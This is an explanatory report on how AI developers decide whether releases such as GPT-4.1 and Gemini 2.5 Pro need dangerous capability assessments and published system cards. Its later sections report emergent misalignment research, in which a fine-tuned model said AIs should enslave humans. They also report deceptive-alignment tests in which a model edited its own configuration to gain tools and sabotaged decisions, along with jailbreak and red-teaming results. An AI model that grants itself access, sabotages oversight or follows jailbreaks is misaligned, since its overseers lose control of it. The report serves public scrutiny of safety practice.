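# When AI developers decide that a release does not need a dangerous capability assessment

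## What triggers a dangerous capability assessment and who decides

A dangerous capability assessment uses tests and expert judgment to evaluate whether an AI model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind assess their own models, mostly before release, and report the results in a system card or model card. They do not run a full assessment for every release. Someone at the company first decides whether a new model needs one, and several public disputes in 2025 and 2026 were about that decision.

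### From test results to safeguards

Most developers look for the same few abilities. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It lists three abilities as the most common: helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Some companies add others, such as a model's ability to copy itself across servers or deceive its developers.

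The tests range from cheap to very expensive. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic tested the model on a public biology benchmark, measured how well it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices. A weak score is ambiguous because the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. Developers therefore commit to testing versions that do not refuse harmful requests, with good tools and plenty of inference compute (the computation a model uses while answering).

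OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes how it usually assesses a model. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with score limits it sets in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also uses expert red-teamers (people who try to get harmful results out of the model), outside consultants and "resource-intensive" third-party tests. People at the company then use the results to make what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment.

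Outsiders can see some of this in a model's system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, quotes OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing the model. Published cards can still mislead. According to the same proposal, some reports give results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

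A safety framework is a developer's written policy for acting on assessment results. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and pairs each with safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong security around the model, and strong protections against misuse before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, for instance because it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

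A developer may act on a capability threshold before anyone has shown that a model crossed it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion.

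Anthropic ties safeguards to capability thresholds less closely than it used to. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to commit to adopting the second set on its own.

### The decision before the tests

All of this applies to a model only once the developer decides it is in scope. The scope trigger is the condition that makes an assessment or report mandatory, and the scope determination is the developer's decision about whether a release meets that condition.

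OpenAI's framework applies to a deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that earlier safeguards do not cover. Anthropic must produce a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. Both rules require developers to estimate a model's abilities before deciding whether to assess it fully, but the full assessment is the best way to make that estimate. Developers can partly avoid this problem by screening models with tests that need few resources and saving the more intensive tests for models that do well, which is roughly Microsoft's approach. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, goes further and presumes that a model is safe on a given ability if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another developer's model that is definitively below the threshold.

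Under the published policies, the developer decides whether a release needs an assessment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Outside reviewers may comment on a finished risk report, but they don't help decide which releases get their own analysis. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

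It is doubtful how far these documents bind anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this is a harsh standard for a young field, but their finding about vague wording does not depend on it. The frameworks qualify important decisions with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who can veto what.

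Developers also have an incentive to avoid finding dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, relays one justification for the company's 2026 rewrite of its policy. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Developers presumably have the same incentive when they decide whether a model needs an assessment, and perhaps a stronger one, since they cannot find that a model has crossed a threshold if they never test it. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must provide risk analyses.

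Developers have legitimate reasons not to run a full assessment for every release. Full assessments take specialists, outside testers and time, and developers release many versions a year, some barely different from the last. OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* that it now releases better models more often than ever, and therefore needs tests that scale, with "periodic deeper dives" to validate them. Anthropic similarly says that one analysis might cover a broad category of models. Requiring the full procedure for every minor update would probably make the assessments less thorough. Developers therefore need some rule for which releases get one, and the difficulty is where that rule draws the line and who gets to read it.

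### Four kinds of trigger

The triggers in company policies and in law are mostly of four kinds:

- A label: the rule covers "frontier" models, and someone has to say whether the word fits.
- A measured change: the developer compares the new model with a reference model, often the last one it fully assessed, and the rule applies once the gap is large enough.
- Training compute: the rule covers models whose training used more than a stated amount of computation.
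- Release status: the rule applies when a model reaches the public or a particular stage, such as general availability, so that a preview or an internal tool may fall outside it.

A trigger based on how a release is labeled is loose, because developers can apply labels freely. A trigger based on measured change seems firmer, but it depends on which earlier model the developer compares against and what it measures. METR quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that used a fourfold rise in "effective compute" in risk-relevant areas, while Google DeepMind looks for a "material increase in performance", which is more open to dispute.

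Training compute is the trigger that leaves developers the least room for judgment, because it is a quantity they know before anyone tests the model. But it is becoming a less reliable proxy for capability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, including letting models use more computation when they answer. A developer could add considerable dangerous capability this way without increasing training compute much.

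One advantage of using release status as the trigger is that the date is visible. But the developer decides what to call each stage, so a model that thousands of people are using may still officially be a preview.

Actual rules tend to combine these triggers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, which combines a label, a change and a release status. Some rules also set a schedule. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice must give regulators an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, and Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months whether or not it has released anything. A date is harder to dispute than a term like "substantially modified", though a fast-moving company can release a lot in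 six months.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

When critics accuse a developer of breaking its word, they often mean one of two sets of voluntary commitments.

The earlier commitments date from July 21, 2023. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the seven original companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to internal and external red-teaming for major public releases, covering biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, among others. They also agreed to publish reports on significant new public releases, including the results of dangerous capability tests "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

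Both pledges cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Within days, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excludes any model no more capable than GPT-4, then the best available, and probably also specialized systems without GPT-4's breadth (CNAS, 2023). A model could be the best in the world at finding software flaws and still not be the most powerful "overall".

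The wording also leaves the date of comparison unclear. The text describes the frontier as "any currently released models, including GPT-4", and "currently" could mean July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means July 2023, the threshold is GPT-4, and the flagship models of 2025 easily exceed it. If it means the day of each release, a company has to report only on a model that is more capable than everything else on the market, so even a strong model would need no report if it ranked second.

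The second set of commitments came out of a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models before deployment, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also promised to be open with the public about how they do this, except where openness would increase risk or disproportionately expose sensitive commercial information.

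*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, applies only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It therefore covers a model that equals the best existing one, which the White House wording excludes. A model slightly behind the best is arguably outside both texts.

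Neither text specifies who decides whether a particular model qualifies, and neither sets a deadline for publishing the results. The lack of a deadline matters a good deal when a report is late.

### Not assessed, not published, published late

A missing system card can mean three different things, and public arguments often run them together.

If the developer has not assessed the model, even the developer can only infer from earlier models what it can do in the dangerous areas. A framework may allow this. For example, under the Anthropic policy that METR quotes, a model below the "notably more capable" standard needed no further testing. In a middle case, the developer runs only the basic screening tests.

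A developer may also have assessed the model without publishing the results. The company can then act on what it found, but outsiders must rely on its account. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*) that testing had taken place before release and that a report was "forthcoming". If that was accurate, the complaint against Google concerned unpublished results, a serious problem but a different one from releasing an untested model.

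The report can also arrive late. Nolan and Kahn give the example of OpenAI's Deep Research, whose system card came out weeks after the product, so outsiders could check the reasoning only after people were already using it. SB 53 addresses this delay by requiring the large developers it covers to publish their summaries before or when they deploy.

On the day of release, outsiders can't tell a model that nobody assessed from one whose results are unpublished. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting, would have developers report when they ran their tests and released the results, and explain how they deal with "file-drawer" risks, meaning tests that someone ran but never reported. An outsider could use those dates to tell these cases apart.

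### The claims that developers make

Seven claims recur in the disputes of 2025 and 2026. Outsiders can check some of them by testing the released model, but others are about what a word or clause means, which no test will settle.

| Claim | Main releases in dispute | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| It is not a frontier model | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | The definition of a label |
| It is experimental | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | The stage of release at which a report falls due |
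| It is an incremental update | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | The distance from a reference model |
| It adds no marginal capability, meaning nothing beyond what available models already let people do | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A comparison with other developers' models |
| It derives from a tested model, for instance by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) | Flash, mini and distilled models | Whether the larger model's results hold for the smaller one |
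| It is the same model in another mode | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | Whether more inference compute changes the result |
| The written rule does not apply | Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI) and OpenAI's 2026 releases | The reading of a particular clause |

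## GPT-4.1, released as "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, along with two smaller versions, mini and nano. At first only developers could use it, through OpenAI's API (which lets other programs call a model). The company advertised large gains in coding and in handling long documents, but it published no system card. Spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

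Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing a developer's safety testing, though he acknowledged that they are voluntary. In 2023, OpenAI had called them "a key part" of its approach to accountability. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important, since a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk.

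Amdo's answer was about publication, so it leaves open whether OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 for dangerous capabilities and kept the results private, or ran no such tests because it considered the model out of scope.

OpenAI gave a fuller defense a month later, on May 14, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and GPT-4.1 mini for everyone. It had planned to offer GPT-4.1 only in the API, but users asked for it in ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, wrote on X that day that GPT-4.1 adds no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as audio) or ways of interacting with the model, and that it "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He said the safety considerations were therefore "substantial" but different from those for frontier models (quoted in Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*).

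Heidecke's argument is easier to check than Amdo's because it names a reference model, o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). But OpenAI released o3 on April 16, two days after GPT-4.1. The company presumably had most of its o3 test results when GPT-4.1 came out, though nobody outside could have looked them up that day.

### What OpenAI's framework required

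OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, so the older version was still the public one on launch day. Fortune (2025) reports that under the older version, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Read literally, that rule requires a risk score for every model OpenAI deploys. Adler also complained that OpenAI had quietly backed off an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models, meaning existing models that a developer has trained further. He thought removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer about the change.

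OpenAI evidently wanted outsiders to judge GPT-4.1 by the new version of its framework. When a reporter asked about the missing report, a spokesperson cited the framework's scope clause, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The clause covers "any new or updated deployment" with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless "an existing Safeguards Report" already addresses the risks.

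GPT-4.1 was clearly a new deployment. The exception for existing Safeguards Reports probably doesn't matter, because OpenAI introduced those reports in the same version of the framework. So the case depends on whether GPT-4.1 had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

GPT-4.1 probably didn't reach High, the lower of the two thresholds, which is still demanding. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. In AI research, a model must help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI wrote in the framework that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If that was true of its best reasoning models, it was very likely true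 of GPT-4.1. But OpenAI also described itself as "on the cusp" of systems that could create such risks, so GPT-4.1 may not have been far below the threshold.

The framework gives four examples of deployments it covers, and GPT-4.1 fits none of them cleanly:

- "Every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release. The framework names o1 and o3 as instances but does not define the term, which leads back to the label in dispute.
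- Any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially extends what is possible. GPT-4.1 is a model rather than a finished agent, though OpenAI advertised it as "considerably more effective at powering agents".
- A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or adding major features. This would apply only if GPT-4.1 counted as an update to GPT-4o, the general-purpose model it improved on. In that case the increase in maximum input from 128,000 tokens (word fragments) to a million might qualify.
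- Incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". GPT-4.1's gains over GPT-4o were significant, as the scores below show, but only OpenAI knows whether it expected them.

A footnote adds that models derived from one below the High threshold will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain. Outsiders could not tell whether the footnote applied to GPT-4.1 either. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that OpenAI did not disclose the model's architecture, training data or training methods.

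When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, makes the final decision. Neither Amdo nor Heidecke mentioned such a decision for GPT-4.1 in their quoted remarks.

So OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the framework did not require an assessment, but its case for publishing nothing is weaker. In the framework, OpenAI promises to release results for "major deployments", another term it leaves undefined. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and listed the releases for which it had already done so: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

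OpenAI says GPT-4.1 outperforms GPT-4o "across the board". One could reply that GPT-4o was at the frontier when it came out in 2024 and that the frontier had since moved. That reply doesn't work for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI said on the day of its release that it was not a frontier model.

The spokesperson also cited OpenAI's 2023 voluntary commitment, which doesn't make clear which date's frontier a new model should be compared with. The commitment covers neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-4.5 if they are compared with the frontier on the day of release, but it almost certainly covers GPT-4.1 if the comparison is with GPT-4.

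### GPT-4.5 had the same label and a full assessment

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, less than seven weeks before GPT-4.1. The original version of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) states that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" because it added no frontier capabilities beyond those of earlier reasoning models and scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of OpenAI's dangerous capability tests.

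The line was gone within hours. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reports that the company deleted it "for reasons unclear", and the current web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* does not include it. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, thought it was wrong to say GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, because it was the largest model the public had been able to try. Lambert was judging by size and OpenAI by test results, and since "frontier" has no agreed definition, neither was obviously wrong.

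More importantly for GPT-4.1, OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 extensively despite the "not a frontier model" label. It ran automated dangerous capability tests throughout training and again on the version it launched. It gave the model twelve attempts at each of more than 100 hacking exercises. GPT-4.5 solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level, and OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk low. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and rated the risk medium.

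Outside groups also tested GPT-4.5. METR had seven days with an earlier version and estimated that it could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own), found that GPT-4.5 scored between GPT-4o and o1.

In February, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and published the tests behind that conclusion. In April, it used the same phrase as its reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1. OpenAI did not defend this decision by pointing to differences between the models, although these might have justified it. GPT-4.5 was its largest model, and it makes sense to test a model larger than any before it, even if the results turn out to be modest.

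OpenAI also replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, said OpenAI would turn off GPT-4.5 in the API on July 14, 2025, because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost. Developers who switched to GPT-4.1 moved from a model with a published assessment to one without.

### How capable GPT-4.1 was

The launch post compares GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's earlier models on dozens of benchmarks. The table gives some of the results, as percentages, for coding, long documents, science and mathematics.

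| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (editing code) | 52.9 | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| SWE-Lancer (software tasks, scored by their dollar value) | 35.1 | 32.6 | 37.3 | 32.1 | 18.0 |
| OpenAI-MRCR, 128,000 tokens (telling apart two similar passages in a long text) | 57.2 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 22.1 | 18.7 |
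| Graphwalks, under 128,000 tokens (following links through a long text) | 61.7 | 41.7 | 72.3 | 62.0 | 51.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |

Some of these gaps are a little smaller than they look. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because it could not run them, and GPT-4.1's score falls to 52.1% if they count as failures. GPT-4o's science score rises to about 54% if its answers are read differently. GPT-4.1 still scores higher than GPT-4o on every row.

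GPT-4.1 is far behind the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini in mathematics and clearly behind in science, which makes Heidecke's claim about their successor, o3, easy to believe for general reasoning. But GPT-4.1 beat both models on SWE-bench and scored more than twice as high as either on the test with similar passages. It can also take in a million tokens, which OpenAI says is more than eight copies of the code for React, a widely used programming library. The post has no figures for o3, so it doesn't show whether o3 was also better at working with very long inputs.

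Although none of these benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, they matter because Heidecke's standard was "intelligence", and GPT-4.1's position relative to other models varies a good deal by task.

### Safety results published after the release

OpenAI launched its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of safety scores, on the day it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. The page covers harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), factual errors, and conflicts between instructions. It has no tests of biological, cyber or AI research capabilities. OpenAI describes the results as a subset of its safety evaluations and advises reading them alongside each model's system card, but GPT-4.1 has no system card.

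Most of GPT-4.1's scores were ordinary. VentureBeat lists 0.99 out of 1 for avoiding unsafe answers to standard harmful requests, 0.86 on a harder set, and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks. GPT-4.5's card gives very similar figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

The exception was StrongReject, an academic benchmark of common jailbreak techniques. OpenAI scores it by how safely a model responds to the most effective 10% of techniques for each prompt. GPT-4.1 scored 0.23. In February, OpenAI had reported 0.37 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for GPT-4.5 and 0.87 for o1. eWeek reported that scores on the new page ranged from 0.23 to 0.85, which puts GPT-4.1 at the bottom, and VentureBeat noted that it scored below o3. OpenAI sometimes revises its tests, so small differences between February and May may mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models is too large to explain that way.

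A joint evaluation that Anthropic and OpenAI published in August 2025 points the same way. It tested their public models in simulated scenarios. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

Independent testers had begun earlier. SplxAI, a company that sells security testing, published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) eight days after the launch. It set up a financial advice chatbot with 11 security rules in its instructions and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic or allow deliberate misuse.

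That headline figure probably overstates the difference between the models. The company had written the instructions for GPT-4o, and OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 takes prompts more literally. When the testers rewrote the instructions from scratch using OpenAI's advice, the results improved, though the rewrite took four to five hours. The finding is still useful to a business that swaps one model for the other and keeps its old instructions, but it provides no evidence about weapons or cyberattacks.

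In February 2025, researchers published a paper on what they called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one subject causes harmful behavior well beyond that subject. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which a novice asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model eight neutral questions on unrelated subjects. When asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. On other questions, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or expressed admiration for Nazis.

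In the researchers' controls, models gave essentially no such answers after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a good reason. The model trained on insecure code without such a reason still refused most harmful requests, so it was not simply jailbroken. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an April 2025 talk, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at substantially higher rates than GPT-4o after the same kind of training.

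Follow-up work suggests that this behavior is easy to miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful and harmless conversations. When the model's instructions mentioned coding, it gave more misaligned answers the larger the share of insecure code in its training mix. In a repeat of the experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on standard questions at every mixture, but it gave misaligned answers when its instructions mentioned coding.

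It would be unfair to blame the missing system card for this. The phenomenon had been known for two months when GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI's cards did not normally test for it, and it requires someone to train the model on bad data. But GPT-4.1 is a clear case of a newer model reacting worse than its predecessor to the same training, and the launch benchmarks gave no reason to expect it.

### Whether a weaker model needs its own assessment

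The best argument for OpenAI is that o3 was more capable than GPT-4.1 and had its own assessment. If a stronger model is below the High threshold, a weaker one should be too, and testing it would take specialists' time and yield little information. This is a decent reason to skip dangerous capability tests, but a much weaker reason to publish no system card, because a card also covers how a model behaves.

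The argument holds only if the two models rank in the same order in every risk area. A single ranking by "intelligence" can't establish that, and GPT-4.1's mixed results against o1 and o3-mini give some reason to doubt it. The doubt is greatest for tasks with long inputs, such as searching a large body of code for flaws. It is small for biology, since nothing in the benchmarks suggests that GPT-4.1 knew or reasoned about science better than the reasoning models. GPT-4.5's card partly supports OpenAI, because that large model without step-by-step reasoning scored below the reasoning models on most of the dangerous capability tests. But OpenAI learned this by running the tests, and a few of the automated ones that take little effort to run would have shown how GPT-4.1 compared.

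The argument also assumes that GPT-4.1's safeguards were about as good as o3's, but o3 did better both on StrongReject and in the joint evaluation with Anthropic. More capable models can be harder to misuse, partly because developers can train them to reason about whether to refuse. OpenAI could answer that its framework requires strong safeguards only for models that reach High, so weak safeguards on a less capable model don't bring that model into scope. That reading is correct, but because the framework allows weaker safeguards on less capable models, a customer choosing between GPT-4.1 and o3 would have wanted a system card.

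The remaining assumption concerns access, and Heidecke's claim of no new "ways of interacting" covers only part of it. People prompted GPT-4.1 in the usual way, but Evans and colleagues were also fine-tuning it within weeks of its release, and OpenAI's framework lists enabling fine-tuning as a change that can make an earlier assessment out of date. GPT-4.1 also cost only $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, while GPT-4.5 had launched at $75 and $150, according to Interconnects. A lower price does not make a model more capable on any single attempt, but it lets an attacker make many more attempts for the same money. This is especially relevant to cybersecurity, where OpenAI's threshold is partly about removing bottlenecks to attacks at scale.

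## Gemini 2.5 Pro, released as "experimental" without a model card

On March 25, 2025, nearly three weeks before GPT-4.1 came out, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google advertised it as its most capable model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". According to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the model went to the top of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and beat its main rivals on seven of twelve benchmarks. Google never disputed that such a model needed a report, but argued that the report was not due yet because the release was "experimental".

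Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave that explanation on April 3. As TIME later summarized it, Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback, improves them, and publishes a model card at the production launch. Doshi added that Google had already run safety tests. But this release was hardly limited, since Google had opened the model days earlier to all of Gemini's free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Google had written on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

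### How long users waited

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 0 |
| April 3 | Doshi explains the missing card | 9 |
| April 9 | Nolan and Kahn publish their inquiry in Fortune | 15 |
| April 16 | Google publishes a short model card | 22 |
| April 28 | Google expands the card and adds dangerous capability results | 34 |
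| May 9 | Google revises the card to cover a new version of the model | 45 |
| June 17 | Google makes the model generally available and publishes a technical report | 84 |
| August 29 | 60 UK lawmakers publish an open letter | 157 |

Users therefore had the model for 22 days before Google published a model card and 34 days before it published a dangerous capability result. The April 16 card was six pages long, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). It mentioned dangerous capability tests but gave no results from them. Its safety scores mainly compared how often the model and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro broke Google's content rules.

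### Release status as the trigger

Google explained more of its publication rule at the top of that first card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It promised a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", with the next to follow after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised "additional reports focused on dangerous capability evaluations", to appear "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

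So Google was due to publish a model card at the production launch, a technical report after the family became generally available, and dangerous capability reports at regular intervals. None of these dates depended on when the public got access. By May 9, Google had changed the plan. Its revised *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) omits the promise of separate dangerous capability reports and includes the results instead.

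Google also applied the status labels less strictly than the rule suggests. It called the April document a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "Preview", but the benchmark scores in it came from the experimental model of March 25. In a footnote to the May version, Google said it would now use "Experimental (03-25)" for what it had previously called "Preview". In the card, the two labels referred to the same model. Because the rule depended on release status, Google could decide when a report was due by choosing what to call the model.

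Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change much in its first six weeks, so a report on the March version would still have given readers most of what they needed to know about the one dated May 6. Between the two versions, its score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond went from 84% to 83%, and the number of medium-difficulty cybersecurity challenges it solved rose from 11 to 13 out of 28. Coding improved more. There is a decent argument for waiting, because an early model may change before launch and a report on it could soon be out of date. But people who want to misuse a model can do so while it is experimental.

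Google used a different trigger for testing. According to the model card, Google's Frontier Safety Framework has the company test its frontier models at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability. Google compares the results with alert thresholds, which it sets well below the capability thresholds it calls "critical capability levels". If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the corresponding capability threshold.

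By this reasoning, Google was already confident from its tests of Gemini 2.0 that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. This assumption proved correct, though 2.5 exceeded one of the alert thresholds. But this approach allows a developer to release a model before testing it for dangerous capabilities, based on its predecessor's results.

### What the dangerous capability tests found

Google tested the model in four areas and concluded that it had not reached any capability threshold. The results below are for the March version and come from Google's May 9 model card.

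Cybersecurity was the most worrying area. One of Google's two cybersecurity thresholds concerns models that drastically cut the cost of attacking poorly defended organizations, for example by automating the whole attack. Google tested for this with exercises in which the model had to break into a simulated server and find hidden information. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy exercises, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones.

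The other threshold concerns models that cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less of what it was with the AI tools of 2024. Google tested for this with a newer benchmark of skills that real attackers need, such as reconnaissance and staying hidden. The model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, where "hard" means the level of an experienced professional. Google judged that the model still lacked some of the skills needed for real operations. But it had passed the alert threshold, and Google thought that revisions "in the next few months" might reach the capability threshold. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

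An alert threshold is meant to give early warning, so this result does not show that the release was dangerous. But the missing model card contained important information. Without it, outsiders had no way to know that for 34 days the public was using a model capable enough to trigger one of Google's own warnings.

**Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.** A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. On multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry, the model scored higher than every earlier Gemini model. Experts also asked it open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Its answers were often more accurate and detailed than those of its predecessors, and some were "potentially actionable". Google concluded that the model offered a small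 advantage over searching the internet but did not reliably get a user past the hardest steps. Google left the open-ended chemistry assessment to outside testers, whose findings are not in the card.

To test the model's AI research ability, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take people several hours each. It skipped the other two because they need internet access. The model card gives an average score of 0.73, where 1 matches a good human-written solution. Google had recalculated that score for the May version, but elsewhere in the card it still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. The two figures seem inconsistent. Google also had no dedicated test for whether the model could substantially speed up AI progress, so it answered "likely no" on that threshold.

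The **deceptive alignment** tests assessed whether the model could secretly undermine human control. It passed 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of situational awareness (understanding and using facts about its own deployment). Its best situational awareness result was on a task that required editing a configuration file to give itself more tools, which it did in 46% of 50 attempts. In a stealth test that involved sabotaging decisions, it succeeded about 45% of the time, close to the human rate.

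### Whether Google ran the tests before the release

Before the March 25 release, Google completed at least the "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" mentioned in its April 2 statement to Nolan and Kahn. These mostly check whether a model follows content policies. The statement did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, which covers dangerous capability tests.

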